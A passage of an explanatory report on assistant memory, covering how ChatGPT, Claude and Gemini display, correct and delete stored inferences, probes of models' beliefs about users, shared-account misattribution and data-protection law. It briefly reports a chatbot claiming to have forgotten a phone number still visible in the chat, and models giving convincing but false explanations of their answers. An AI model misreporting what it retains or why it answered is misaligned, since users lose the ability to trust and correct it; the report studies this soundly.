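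Overload is a more practical worry. Zhang and colleagues warn that giving users more control can also give them more mental work, until they tire of privacy choices. The ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study who had any memories averaged about 32 short sentences each, which isn't much to read. But a system that makes inferences freely can produce several times as many, as GPT-5.5 did in the trial with invented people. A page that long should start with the entries that have recently affected answers or that could do harm if they were wrong.

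Offering explanations when people want them also helps. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that explanations are particularly effective when users ask for them or when the system has done something unexpected. A sugar-free birthday cake is unexpected, so the assistant could put a small "Why?" link beside the recipe, which Ana could ignore when she doesn't need it.

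A display can also reassure people too much. If Ana reads a list and finds no mistakes, she may think the assistant assumes nothing else about her, and she may also trust it on unrelated matters. Ten of TalkTuner's users linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had guessed their characteristics correctly, but a chatbot that knows Ana's age can still be wrong about medicine. According to Huang and colleagues, past attempts to explain AI decisions have often had a negligible effect on how much people over-rely on a system or how well their trust matches its reliability.

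However, people can be falsely reassured without any display, like the interviewees who thought that ChatGPT's memory ended with the conversation. A display can also reduce misplaced trust. One woman using TalkTuner got better answers after she set her gender to male, and became more critical of the chatbot as a result. Telling users plainly what a display leaves out, and testing whether they understand this, is a better response to the risk of false reassurance than showing them nothing.

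### Memory pages that people don't find

A memory page can't help people who never reach it. Xu and colleagues tested this as part of a wider study of what people want assistants to forget. They first collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had told an assistant something and later wished it would forget. They sorted the information into 15 categories, which included familiar ones, such as health and finances, and some that privacy rules seldom list, such as negative self-image and conflicts with friends or colleagues.

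They then built FENCE, a filter that users set up once by choosing which categories to protect. A language model checks each message, and if it finds something in a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory. A banner above the message box names the category, so users can see what the system has concluded while they are still typing.

Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version with only an ordinary memory page. With each, they sent a prepared message about a sensitive situation and then imagined that they didn't want the assistant to keep it. With the ordinary version, only three found the memory page without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One of those who asked then tested the chatbot, which said it no longer remembered the phone number. The number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant responded, "I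 don't believe it."

Twelve of the 15 participants found memory easier to understand with FENCE. Median ratings of usability and trust also rose. Mental effort fell slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the banner, because FENCE also blocked memories and began with a short introduction to how memory works. The participants had all wanted an assistant to forget something before, so they may have welcomed such a tool more than other people would. Still, most people who cared about the problem didn't find the memory page available to them, so a display inside the conversation has a much better chance of reaching them.

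### Five ways to show a memory

The options differ mainly in when people see them and how much they cover.

| Way of showing | What Ana can check | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | Every stored entry | All of them, if she never opens the page |
| Summary | The overall picture | A false detail that the summary omits or blends with others |
| Notice when the assistant saves something | A new entry, while she remembers what she meant | Inferences that the assistant makes later, when it merges memories |
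| Explanation beside an answer | The memories behind that answer | False memories that haven't affected an answer yet |
| Disclosure on request | Whatever she thinks to ask about | Anything she doesn't ask about, or that the model leaves out |

An explanation beside the answer is probably the most useful way to find misattribution, because it appears just when a false memory has had an effect. Ana also needs access to a full list of inferences so that she can find errors before they affect her. A summary can introduce that list but should not replace it. Notices, like questions, are best kept for inferences that could do serious harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that assistants present significant inferences to the user as hypotheses to confirm.

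Disclosure on request deserves care because asking the chatbot was the most common reaction in Xu and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues point out that language models often explain their own answers with reasons that sound convincing but are false. A model's account of what it remembers could be wrong in the same way. If Ana asks what the assistant knows about her, ordinary software should therefore fetch the stored entries and show them to her, so that the answer doesn't depend on the model's recall.

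### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

ChatGPT has two main displays. A memory summary gives an overview of what ChatGPT may use, and a "Sources" link can appear below an answer that drew on personal information. The link can lead to a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email from a connected account. OpenAI says that neither display is complete. The summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources ChatGPT doesn't list individually. ChatGPT could therefore still suggest a sugar-free cake to Ana even if her summary doesn't mention insulin.

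ChatGPT's older memory system shows a list of individual memories, and some users can still switch back to it. The new summary is easier to read but harder to check, because a missing entry no longer means that the fact is gone from ChatGPT's memory.

Claude comes closer to a full list. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026), everything Claude remembers is in a set of short files that users can read and edit. The files don't include everything Claude can look up. On paid plans, it can also search past chats, and it links to the ones it used. If a user turns memory off for one chat, Claude saves nothing from it to the files but can still find it in a later search.

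Claude also shows a notice whenever it saves something about a sensitive topic such as health or religion, which it does only if the user has turned on a setting. Older versions of the mobile app can't display this notice, so Claude doesn't save such information there. This is a sensible rule that other developers could copy.

For other topics, Claude now saves memories during the conversation instead of afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* criticises this for removing the pause at the end of a chat, when a user might have decided that the chat wasn't worth keeping. That pause can only have helped people who knew about memory and stopped to think. But without it, a borrowed account can have a new memory before the borrower's conversation is over.

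Xu and colleagues, who consulted Google's help pages in September 2026, report that Gemini can draw on emails, files, photos, calendar events, contacts and locations, and on inferences that combine these sources. A list of memories saved from chats would therefore leave out much of what Gemini can use. To remove something that came from a connected app, users may have to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the app, because Gemini could get it again from either.

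Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the features that developers have the least reason to build. All three companies already let users review memories, so requiring only a memory page would change little. It would help more to require each company to state exactly what its page leaves out.

### What the network assumes without storing it

Even a complete list of memories would leave out some of what an assistant infers about a user. During a conversation, the model can form assumptions about the user and adapt its answers to them without saving them. For example, it might infer Ana's income from her spelling and her questions about rent, even if her page has no entry for income. Deleting every memory wouldn't prevent this, because the model can make the same inference in the next chat.

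TalkTuner tries to make such guesses visible. As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues used Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta with 5,120 activations at each layer for each piece of text. For each category, such as "female" or "older adult", they trained a linear probe, which is a simple formula for estimating a characteristic from the activations:

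*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂₀*x*₅₁₂₀)

Here each *x* is an activation, each *w* is a weight that the probe learns from examples, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. TalkTuner displays the result as a percentage.

The examples were 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or economic status. The researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained the probe on the activations at that point. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

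Users could also change a guess. TalkTuner would then add numbers to the model's activations while it wrote its answer, to push it towards the chosen category. Reading a list of memories would not reveal the effects of this. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's economic status to low, it wrote that there were no direct flights. A participant planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives made the same change and got an eight-day itinerary.

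The probes did worse with real people than with invented ones. After six turns of conversation, they identified age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The study included only 11 women and 8 men, so the gap could partly be chance, but it had noticeable effects. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. If a display is wrong about women more often, women will have to spend more time correcting it.

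A display of what a model has inferred about a user can be accurate even when the inference is wrong. TalkTuner showed one man that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, and the chatbot was recommending dresses to him. Users need to see mistaken inferences like this one. A display that didn't match the model's inference would be a worse failure.

### Whether such a display can be trusted

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) questioned what TalkTuner's high scores show. A probe can score well without revealing anything about the model if the answer can be worked out from the text alone. Garg trained a simple classifier that counted short sequences in the same role-played conversations, without access to the model's activations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, and the scores of all TalkTuner's reading probes fell within its margin of error.

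Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it covers:

(probe's score − score from text alone) / (best possible score − score from text alone)

Suppose a probe scores 0.96 and the text alone gives 0.95. If a perfect score is 1, the probe has covered only 0.01 of the remaining 0.05, or 20%.

As Garg says, the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these characteristics internally. Language models wrote the conversations to reveal the characteristics, so any method could do well on them. The criticism doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' finding that changing the activations changed the answers, but that finding shows only that the model can respond to such a change. The model may not have been using the same information beforehand. The percentages on a dashboard could therefore be good guesses based on the user's words, while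 users think they are seeing the model's own assumptions.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) tests the connection more directly. A model first reads a conversation, usually a real chat or an attempt to get round a model's safety rules. It then answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the person has a low, middle or high income. The probabilities it gives to the answers count as its belief, whether or not they are true of the user.

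Next, they train a small add-on that compresses the model's activations for that conversation into 128 numbers and inserts these into a copy of the model. The copy receives the questions but not the conversation. Training succeeds to the extent that the copy's answers match the original's, so the 128 numbers have to encode what the original model inferred about the user.

The researchers can then change a belief by editing the compressed numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped the model's answers about the chosen characteristic 78% of the time, compared with 21% for equally large edits to the ordinary activations and 13% for random edits. Editing a belief could also change a film recommendation or the main character of a story while the prompt stayed the same. They also found that a model's beliefs about its user can influence its safety behaviour.

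The method is still imprecise. Edits to one characteristic flipped answers about the others 37% of the time, so a user who corrected the model's inference about their income might unintentionally change its inference about their education. The method's advantage over ordinary activations was also smaller in the two other models tested.

Probes trained on artificial examples can also do poorly on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on prompts with an added cue about the user scored an F1 of at least 0.98 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at detecting what models had inferred about users in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on that task. TalkTuner's probes were trained on whole role-played conversations instead of single cues, so they may not fail as badly, but a developer would have to check this with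 real chats.

None of this is ready to replace a written list. Belief Self-Distillation covers only 13 characteristics, chosen in advance, and none of them would reveal a model's inference that Ana has diabetes. Newer methods use a second language model to describe activations in words and could answer more open-ended questions. But according to Huang and colleagues, expert auditors are still the main users of such tools, and few interfaces to a model's internals suit ordinary people. For now, developers could use these tools to find which assumptions affect answers most, and state plainly on the memory page that the assistant may also infer things from how people write.

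### When the wrong person is looking

A memory page helps Ana only if she is the one reading it and the entries are about her. Her father may open the page and learn that she asked about a pregnancy test, or she may open it and learn about his insulin. Xu and colleagues include this kind of exposure among the main risks of memory, since friends or others may gain access to an account.

This objection is harder to answer than the other three, because an entry that Ana recognises as false of herself may well be true of someone close to her, so finding the mistake could also reveal that person's secret. Links to sources can make this worse. If Ana clicks on the source of her sugar-free cake recipe, she could land in the middle of her father's conversation. That chat was already in her history, but now a question about a cake would lead her to it.

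Designers have three main ways to limit what each person sees.

| Protection | Keeps Ana's memories from her father | Keeps his illness from Ana |
|---|---|---|
| A separate view for each person | Yes, if he can't open hers | Only if he used his own profile |
| A fresh sign-in before the page opens | Yes, if only Ana can pass it | No |
| Leaving sensitive entries off the page | Mostly | Mostly, but she can't find the error |

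The best solution is to give each person a separate view of what has been inferred about them, provided that people use their own. Claude's workplace plans come close, because each member has a login and the organisation's owners can't view or edit members' individual memories in the settings. But the organisation's data exports include memory entries, so other people may still be able to read them. In a family, separate views fail whenever somebody uses another person's login.

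Requiring a fresh sign-in protects Ana from anyone who picks up her unlocked laptop, but it doesn't protect her father, because Ana will pass the check. It also adds a step to a page that people already struggle to find. One compromise is to require the sign-in only for private entries.

Leaving out sensitive entries gives both people on a shared account some protection, but it hides the errors that could do the most harm. It also depends on software recognising what is sensitive. Xu and colleagues compared four language models with human reviewers on 1,300 messages. The model used in FENCE found 82% of the sensitive categories the reviewers had marked, and the best of the four found 94%. The reviewers hadn't given about a third of the labels each of these two models assigned. A page that relied on either model would show some sensitive entries and hide many harmless ones.

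Worse, a hidden entry could still affect answers. A false memory could then shape Ana's medical advice, and she would have no way to discover it. If an entry is too private to show to whoever has the laptop open, the assistant should not use it to answer that person either.

The father also has a claim to see what the assistant has concluded about him, but he has no page of his own. The best time to show him is while he is typing, because he is the one person who can judge whether the conclusion is correct. For example, the assistant could ask in the chat whether to save that he uses insulin.

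This works only if the notice disappears when he leaves. By default, FENCE keeps a protected chat in the conversation list for 24 hours, with a countdown beside it. That gives Ana a day to open it, and the countdown might make her curious. Guest mode would be safer for someone borrowing an account.

A notice also shouldn't let a guest change the owner's settings. According to Anthropic, the first time Claude declines to save a memory because it mentions a sensitive topic, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on memory for all such topics. On Ana's account, that user might be her father. He could turn the setting on so that the assistant remembers his insulin, and it would then save Ana's health details too. Changing a setting that affects the whole account should require the owner to sign in again.

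Some false memories will already be on Ana's page by the time anyone notices the problem. If the assistant has reason to doubt where an entry came from, it could show her the time of the chat before the content:

> "This entry comes from a chat on 12 May at 7:40 p.m. Was that you?"

If Ana remembers lending her laptop that evening, she can answer no, and the assistant can delete the entry without showing it to her. But she could answer yes out of curiosity and read it, so this protects the father only if she respects his privacy and remembers who had the laptop at the time.

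When thirty people share a company login, any of them could open the memory page, even if it requires a sign-in or an answer to a question about dates. The assistant should therefore save only what all of them may read, such as the department's preferred report format.

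## How people can correct what the assistant believes

If Ana answers that she wasn't the one typing on 12 May, the assistant has to do more than delete the entry "User takes insulin". It may have used that entry to write others, and it could write the same entry again from the chat still in her history.

### Six kinds of correction

People who object to a memory may want different things, and a delete button provides only one of them.

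| What Ana wants | What she might say | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Forget that I was looking for a new job." | The entry goes, along with anything that depends on it |
| Edit | "My sister lives in Leeds, not Leicester." | The value |
| Reassign | "My sister runs marathons. I don't." | The owner label, and any inferences about Ana's fitness |
| Mark as temporary | "I'm only avoiding dairy this month." | The entry gets an end date |
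| Exclude a session | "I wasn't the one typing that evening." | The whole chat stops counting as evidence about Ana |
| Forbid a kind of inference | "Don't guess about my health." | Existing guesses go, and the assistant makes no new ones |

Excluding a session is the most useful of these options on a borrowed account. It covers entries Ana has never seen, and she doesn't have to learn what the chat was about. Reassigning would be a mistake here because "Ana's father takes insulin" would still be in her profile.

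A correction in ordinary words can be ambiguous. If the assistant has stored that Ana takes insulin and she writes "I don't take insulin", the entry may have been false from the start, or she may have stopped taking it. A system that usually updates old facts could change the entry to "User no longer takes insulin", which would still be wrong if she never took it. The assistant should ask whether the entry was ever true.

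ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the source. That suits a true but painful memory, such as a divorce, but it is a poor way to deal with a false one, because Ana would stop seeing the mistake without knowing whether it was gone.

### Why a deleted memory can come back

Suppose Ana deletes "User takes insulin" but not her father's chat. The next time the system goes through her past chats, it finds "I take insulin before dinner" and saves the entry again, because it has no record that she rejected it.

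According to OpenAI's instructions, users who want to remove a saved memory completely have to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They also have to remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off and on again doesn't help, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

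These steps work badly on a shared account. Ana would have to find her father's chat and probably read it to know it was the right one. Deleting it would also remove an answer he might still need.

The assistant could instead keep a record of the rejection, which should usually name the chat rather than the fact. A rule such as "never save that Ana takes insulin" would be dangerous if a doctor prescribed it to her next year, and it would put the word "insulin" back on her account. "Don't use the chat of 12 May as evidence about Ana" avoids both problems and covers anything else her father said in that chat. Some rejections have to name the inference, though. If Ana says she doesn't love golf, the assistant can't exclude every photo taken at a golf course as evidence about her.

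### Following a correction through the system

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes deletion as a cascade, because one fact may exist in chat logs, summaries, search indexes and cached prompts. The invented example below shows what one sentence from Ana's father might have led to.

| Item | Where it came from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "User takes insulin" | The father's message | Remove it |
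| "User is managing diabetes through diet" | The entry above | Remove it |
| "User prefers low-sugar food" | The entry above, and Ana's own request for a low-sugar jam recipe | Rewrite it from the jam request alone |
| Profile summary | All three entries and many others | Rewrite it from what remains |
| Search index | Numerical copies of the entries | Delete the old copies |
| Grocery order with sugar-free chocolate | The profile summary | Cancel it if possible, or tell Ana |

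*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such repairs. The system records a link whenever it uses one item to produce another. When an item turns out to be wrong, the system follows the links to find everything that came from it, directly or indirectly. It takes all of these items out of use before it repairs any of them, so Ana can't get an answer from an old summary in the meantime. Then it rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence. A rebuilt item returns to use only if it passes a check and the items it depends on have been repaired too.

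The researchers tested this on the records of agents that use software tools and carry out long tasks. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use, and at least 92% of later actions still relied on invalid information. Their own method left none in use by design, because it withdraws every linked item and the test assumed that no links were missing.

After a deletion, the system restored 24.6% of the candidates in one set of tasks and 5.5% in the other by trying every possible repair. When the researchers supplied a corrected version of the source, these figures rose to 48.8% and 35.6%. So if Ana knows the right value, asking her for it can save more of her profile than just deleting the wrong one.

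Rebuilding also costs computing time. The method therefore chooses the set of repairs that maximises

total value − *λ* × total cost

where *λ* sets how much cost matters, and it never chooses an item without the items needed to rebuild it. This recovered 91% to 94% of what exhaustive repair did, for 57% to 76% of the cost. For a household profile of a few dozen sentences, a developer could simply rebuild everything.

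Actions need different treatment from beliefs. *MemTX* (2026), another design for agent memory, revokes false beliefs and sets summaries aside until the system can rebuild them. It marks actions such as refunds for reversal where possible and otherwise records them as irreversible. It can't repair anything whose origin the system never recorded. *Always-On Agents* warns that summaries often destroy the record of origin, which is another reason to keep source labels when merging memories. If the labels are gone, the safest repair is to discard the summary and write a new one without the excluded chat.

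Finally, the assistant should tell Ana what it changed. "I removed three entries from that evening and rewrote your summary" is enough. Listing the deleted entries, or keeping their text in a permanent log, would reveal her father's illness. *MemTX* logs every repair, but on a shared account the log should identify entries by number.

### Noticing a change and getting the new value right

A memory system can detect that an entry is out of date and then replace it with another wrong one. The *MemShift* benchmark (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures these two steps separately.

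The researchers generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for each invented person. A memory system derived 48 items about each person. Forty-two were facts it could read from a record, such as an employer or an appointment. The other six depended on the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The researchers then made a change, such as moving a meeting, deleting a record or revising a definition.

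The share of changed items that a system gets right is

(1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *a*

Here *m* is the share of changes it misses, *r* is how often its new value is right when it notices a change, and *a* is how often it is right anyway when it misses one.

After people changed their definitions, a system that never detected the changes got 7.5% of the affected items right. A system that detected nearly every change and used a language model to work out the new values got 6.7%. The scores are almost the same, but the first system needs to detect changes and the second needs a better way to calculate the new values.

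The table shows *r* for Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, and for ordinary software that applied the rules exactly.

| What changed | Defined items, language model | Defined items, exact software | Other items, language model | Other items, exact software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record was revised | 16.3% | 99.7% | 89.1% | 90.7% |
| A definition changed | 6.7% | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| A record was deleted | 11.8% | 100% | 68.1% | 67.5% |

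The language model was about as good as software at simple facts but very poor at values that required counting across many records. All four open-weight models got at most 25% of the changed defined items right, while exact software got at least 91%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, got 91.8% right when it received every relevant record, which took up to 44,357 tokens per value, and 50.0% when it received only a selection. Having the smaller model write a program to do the counting also closed most of the gap.

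Noticing the change mattered most after deletions, because the right response was usually to stop giving the old value. A system that never withdrew entries was correct on 9.0% of the items affected by a deletion, compared with 58.2% for one that withdrew them and had the model derive them again. Six existing memory systems, tested on shorter histories, scored between 32% and 47%. One of them, Mem0, never updated or deleted a memory in the version tested. Adding a rule that withdrew memories when their source record disappeared raised Mem0's accuracy on simple facts by 35.9 percentage points.

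A system that watched only the records the model had cited missed 16.9% of the changed items after revisions and 32.4% after changes of definition. Most of these misses involved new records that became relevant later. Links to evidence can show what to remove after a correction, but the system also has to reconsider some entries as new chats arrive.

To remove "User takes insulin", Ana mainly has to notice it. An entry such as "asks mostly about health" is harder to correct, because the system has to recount her chats without her father's. Ordinary software should do that counting. MemShift used invented people and precise rules, and none of its changes involved a record that turned out to be someone else's. Its percentages may therefore not apply to shared accounts.

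### What deletion does in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The three main products handle deletion differently.

| Action | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | A separately saved memory may remain | Memories from the chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |
| Delete a memory | ChatGPT stops using it, but the chat remains | The change applies to all later conversations, but the chat remains | Users can delete details from the memory summary |
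| Turn memory off | Past chats remain and can produce new memories later | Users choose between pausing memory and erasing it | Users can turn the summary and the use of past chats on or off |

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from view immediately. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already unlinked it from the account. Files saved separately from the chat remain.

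Users can delete a single item from ChatGPT's memory summary, or choose "Delete and turn off memory" to clear everything the summary shows. Neither option deletes past chats. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. It says only that changes to memory can take time to spread through its systems, so Ana can't be sure when a deleted detail will stop affecting answers.

Anthropic says that the older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, drops information from deleted conversations within 24 hours. The new version keeps it until the user deletes the memory too. This helps people who like to clear out their chat history, but it is worse for Ana, who could delete her father's chat and still have his insulin in her profile, with no conversation left to show where it came from. A simple fix would be to ask anyone deleting a chat whether to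 delete its memories too.

Deleting a memory from Claude leaves the original chat available to search. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* points out that saved memory and chat search have separate settings, so users who want to limit what Claude can draw on need to check both.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a past chat if they don't want Gemini to personalise answers with it. Deletion doesn't remove chats that human reviewers have already seen, which Google keeps for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Google also warns that if a fact came from a connected app, deleting the original email or photo may take days to affect Gemini.

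All three companies offer a temporary or incognito chat that doesn't add to memory, but someone has to choose it before the conversation starts. None of their help pages describes a way to mark an existing chat as someone else's. The closest option is ChatGPT's setting to mark a source as not relevant, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this also removes inferences drawn from that source.

### When the evidence contradicts the correction

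Sometimes a user's correction conflicts with a lot of what the assistant has stored. On a shared account, those memories may be weaker evidence than they look. Forty chats about insulin could mean that Ana has diabetes, or that her father borrows her laptop every week.

The assistant should accept what Ana says about her tastes, feelings and identity. If she says she dislikes jazz, a long history of jazz questions doesn't prove her wrong, because she may have been buying records for a friend.

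The assistant should take more care with facts that affect a person's safety. Suppose Ana says that she isn't allergic to penicillin, but last year she wrote that it had put her in hospital. The assistant should mark the allergy as disputed and, once it is sure that it is talking to Ana, explain the conflict. If she still wants the entry deleted, the assistant should delete it. It can ask about allergies whenever she wants advice on medicines, as it would with any new user.

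The owner should be able to delete a memory without proof, because deletion only leaves the assistant with less information. Some edits need more proof than the user's word, such as changing an age from 14 to 19 when that would remove protections for teenagers.

The assistant should defer to Ana about herself, but it can disagree with her about other things. If she writes, "I have a high tolerance, so I can drive after four glasses of wine", the assistant can accept that she doesn't feel drunk but should still tell her not to drive. The same applies when she presents a claim as a correction. "Update your memory: frozen insulin works fine once it thaws" is a false medical claim. The assistant could save it as something Ana believes, but even that is risky, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that stored opinions often affect answers to neutral questions. It is better to correct the claim and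 save nothing.

### Corrections from the wrong person

The most likely bad edit to Ana's profile is an accidental one. For example, her father uses her account to ask for a dinner recipe, gets a vegetarian one because of her memories, and replies, "I'm not vegetarian." He is talking about himself, but the assistant may take this as a correction and delete the memory that Ana is vegetarian. In Claude, a user can change a memory just by saying so in a chat, and the update applies to the next conversation.

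A surprising correction is also evidence that someone else is typing. In the earlier example, co-users account for 2% of Ana's sessions. Suppose her father would deny being vegetarian in one session out of 10, and Ana, who might change her diet one day, in one out of 200. The denial is then 20 times as likely to come from him in a given session, so the odds that a co-user is typing rise from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of about 29%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant shouldn't immediately overwrite a long-standing fact.

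The assistant should follow the correction in the current conversation but hold off on changing the profile. It can then give the father a recipe with meat and show Ana the proposed change later. This also limits the damage if a brother jokingly tells the assistant that she loves liver.

Owners need a way to undo edits that get through. Some versions of ChatGPT include a version history for saved memories. Anthropic doesn't log individual members' memory edits on its workplace plans, which protects privacy when everyone has their own login. But if a team shares one login, nobody can find out who changed an entry or when.

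An undo button conflicts with deletion because the company has to keep what the user deleted. One compromise is for the assistant to stop using the entry immediately but keep it recoverable for a week. The owner could sign in again to erase it permanently before the week is over. Ana should not be able to open an undo copy of an entry from an excluded chat.

Who can correct a co-user's details depends on where the assistant keeps them. If Ana's father has his own profile, only he should be able to edit it. If Ana has told the assistant that he can't eat sugar, that is her report, and she can change or delete it. Her father may know better, so if he borrows the laptop and says he can eat a little, the assistant should give his word more weight when planning his dinner. But it should ask him before adding his version to a profile that Ana can read.

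### Legal rights over inferences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable person. Article 15 lets them get a copy of their data. Article 16, *Right to rectification*, lets them have inaccurate data about themselves corrected "without undue delay". Article 5, as quoted by the Carter Center, requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, even if nobody has complained.

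An assistant's conclusions about Ana probably count as her personal data. The main case is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2017. Nowak had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and asked to see his script. The court ruled that his answers were his personal data, and so were the examiner's comments, even though they were someone else's opinions about him. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities also applied the right to correction to a person's profile as well as to the data used to create it.

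Nowak couldn't use this right to replace his wrong answers with correct ones, because the script was meant to show what he knew on the day. But the court said a record would be inaccurate if, for example, one candidate's answers were attributed to another by mistake. Storing the father's insulin as Ana's is much the same mistake. The transcript of his chat accurately records what somebody typed on 12 May, so Ana could probably demand a correction to the memory but not to the transcript.

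Inferences about probability are harder to challenge. The 2018 guidelines give the example of a patient whom a computer places in a group likely to develop heart disease. The classification may be accurate even if the patient never becomes ill. A company might defend "User may have diabetes" in the same way, but that defence fails if the evidence came from another person.

A March 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) suggests how much proof a company can demand before correcting a memory. A refugee had asked Hungary's asylum authority to correct the gender in its records. The court said that whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which they were collected. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Rules on Right of Rectification of Gender Identity*, the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but not for proof of surgery. A company that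 demanded medical records before deleting "User takes insulin" would be asking for far more than it needs to personalise recipes. While the company checks a disputed fact, the person can use Article 18 of the GDPR to make it restrict its use of that fact, which is similar to holding a memory.

California also gives people a right to correct their data. Loomba and Leong (2026) note in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that the California Consumer Privacy Act expressly treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the company made them itself, although the company needn't reveal trade secrets. The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information a business collected from the consumer. Ana may therefore have a stronger claim to correct a false inference than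 to delete a true one.

### One account, two people's data

The note "User takes insulin" is arguably both Ana's data and her father's, because it describes him and affects how the assistant treats her. The court accepted in *Nowak* that the same information can relate to several people, as an examiner's comments related to both the candidate and the examiner.

If Ana asks for a copy of her data, it will probably include her father's chat. Under the GDPR, such a copy must not harm other people's rights, but the company has no reason to think that anyone else wrote part of it. Her father would find it hard to get a copy of his own chat. He has no account, and a company with reasonable doubts about his identity may ask for more information. He could give the date and wording of his message, but so could anyone who had read it. Asking Ana to make the request for him would mean telling her about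 his illness.

Consent raises a similar problem. In Europe, Google relies on the user's consent for Gemini's memory feature. On Ana's account, Ana gave that consent, even when her father wrote the messages.

California's law defines a household as people who live at one address and share devices or services, and it exempts household data from its rights to access, delete and correct. The exemption prevents one family member from demanding everyone's data, but it could also give a company a reason to refuse both Ana and her father. An entry that names "User" looks like a claim about one person, so the company would have a weak case for calling it household data.

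Excluding the session would settle much of this without a legal request. Ana's profile would no longer list an illness she doesn't have, and the assistant would no longer remember her father's illness. He may still want to keep the chat, while she may want to delete it. Before he hands back the laptop, the assistant could offer to send him a copy and remove the original from her account.

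## How to train an assistant to attribute behaviour correctly

Excluding the evening of 12 May repairs Ana's profile, but the assistant could make the same mistake the next time her father borrows the laptop. To prevent that, a developer can change the software around the model, train the model, or both.

### What software should do and what the model must learn

Ordinary software should make the decisions that a fixed rule can settle, and the model has to make those that depend on what a message means. For example, once the system knows that Ana's father is typing, a filter can keep her private memories out of the prompt every time, while a trained model would usually, but not always, keep them out of its answers.

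| Task | Software | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is typing | Sign-ins, profiles, guest mode | Noticing doubt from the conversation |
| Acting under doubt | Requiring a fresh sign-in for private records | Choosing whether to answer, hold or ask |
| Saving memories | Separate stores, owner and source labels, expiry dates | Working out whom a statement concerns and recording it accurately |
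| Correcting memories | Removing an entry and whatever depends on it | Understanding what the user wants changed |

Deng and Sinchaisri compared a rule with four language models on a related task: filing facts under headings so that a new meeting time replaces the old one. The rule found a heading for 81% of messages, and each language model found one for at least 98%. But the models sometimes chose the wrong heading, and the system then retired an unrelated fact that was still true. The share of prompts that contained the current fact and no outdated or wrong-person fact was 78% with the rule and 56% to 64% with the language models.

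The rule worked because the test used a short list of headings. Ordinary conversation has no such list. When the researchers tried language models without one, the models linked at most about 6% of updates to the facts they replaced. An account usually has a short list of known people, so fixed rules suit owner labels much better than topics.

To apply rules, an assistant also needs to know who is typing, which a sign-in can't confirm on a shared device. *Personalizing LLM Agent Memory Using Biometrics* (2026) proposes attaching biometric data, such as a face or palm print, to each memory. A developer who doesn't want to collect such data has to train the model to recognise when the person typing may not be the one signed in.

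### Building histories with more than one person

A training example needs a history where it is known who typed each message. Ordinary transcripts don't record this, but a developer can create such a history by splicing one person's sessions into another's. For example, the developer could add four sessions from a consenting father to his daughter's history of 200 sessions.

The developer should then add requests the owner makes for other people, quoted material, and hard cases in which the owner is still the speaker but has changed. Each example needs two labels, one for the true speaker and one for the right response.

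| Message on Ana's account | True speaker | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "I take insulin before dinner. Should I skip it if I'm not eating?" | Her father | Answer, and ask before saving |
| "My dad takes insulin. Should he skip it if he's not eating?" | Ana | Answer, and save it only as Ana's report about her father |
| "My cousin wrote, 'I hate living in the city.' How do I reply?" | Ana | Help with the reply, and don't save the view as Ana's |
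| "I was diagnosed with diabetes today. What does insulin do?" | Ana | Answer, and save the diagnosis if Ana allows health memories |
| "What's the capital of Peru?" | Her father | Answer |

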